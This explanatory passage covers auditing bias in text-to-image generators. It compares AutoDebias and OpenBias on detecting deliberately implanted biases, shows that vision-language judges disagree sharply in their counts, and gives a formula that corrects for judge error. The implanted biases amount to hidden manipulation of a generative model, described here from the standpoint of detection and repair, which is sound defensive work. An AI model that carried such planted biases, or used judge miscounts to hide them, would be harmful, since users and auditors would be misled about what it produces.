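AutoDebias was 91.6% accurate at detecting 17 implanted biases from ten pictures, compared with 31.1% for OpenBias. The two averages cover different sets of biases because OpenBias has results for only two of the five categories, general biases and headwear. AutoDebias averaged 97.5% on those two. Annotators also selected pictures that showed only the implanted bias, which makes it easier to spot. The result shows that OpenBias is poorly suited to hidden attacks, but it doesn't show which method is better at finding natural skews.

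AutoDebias then retrains the generator, using CLIP to reward the alternatives. According to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the implanted attributes appeared in 90.1% of pictures before retraining and 20.4% after it.

### When the judge miscounts

Cai and colleagues had three models count the attributes, and their answers sometimes contradict each other completely. The table gives the share of pictures that still showed the bias after repair by AutoDebias or by UCE, an earlier method:

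| Attribute and repair | Qwen2.5-VL | Llama 3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, UCE | 55.0% | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| Race, UCE | 95.0% | 96.7% | 1.7% |
| Red glasses, UCE | 91.7% | 6.7% | 83.3% |
| Race, AutoDebias | 6.7% | 20.0% | 43.3% |
| Average of all 17, AutoDebias | 11.8% | 15.7% | 20.4% |

An auditor using only Llama would conclude that UCE had removed the gender bias, while one using only Gemini would conclude that it had hardly helped. Most of this disagreement is not visible in the averages.

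The judge in *OpenBias* was 92.8% accurate for gender, 72.3% for age and 55.9% for race. If errors on gender are equally likely both ways, the judge would measure a true 80 to 20 split as about 76 to 24, which lowers the measured severity from 0.28 to 0.20. For race, the judge is wrong so often that its counts are weak evidence of what the pictures show. In a user study, people agreed with the pipeline about the direction of a bias in 67% of cases.

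As with wrong tags, errors that mostly go one way can make a balanced set look skewed. FLUX often draws nurses with masks. Suppose half of its nurses are men, but the judge mistakes half of these masked men for women because it associates nursing with women. It would count 75% women and report a severity of 0.19 for a balanced set.

The formula for SPELUNKA's captioner can correct the count if the auditor knows how often the judge errs. With α as the share of women whom the judge labels as women and β as the share of men whom it labels as women,

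true share of women = (observed share − β) / (α − β)

For the nurses, α is 1 and β is 0.5, so the true share is (0.75 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 50%. To estimate α and β, people have to label a random sample of the pictures. The sample must come from the same prompt and generator, because a judge that makes few mistakes on bare faces may make many on masked ones.
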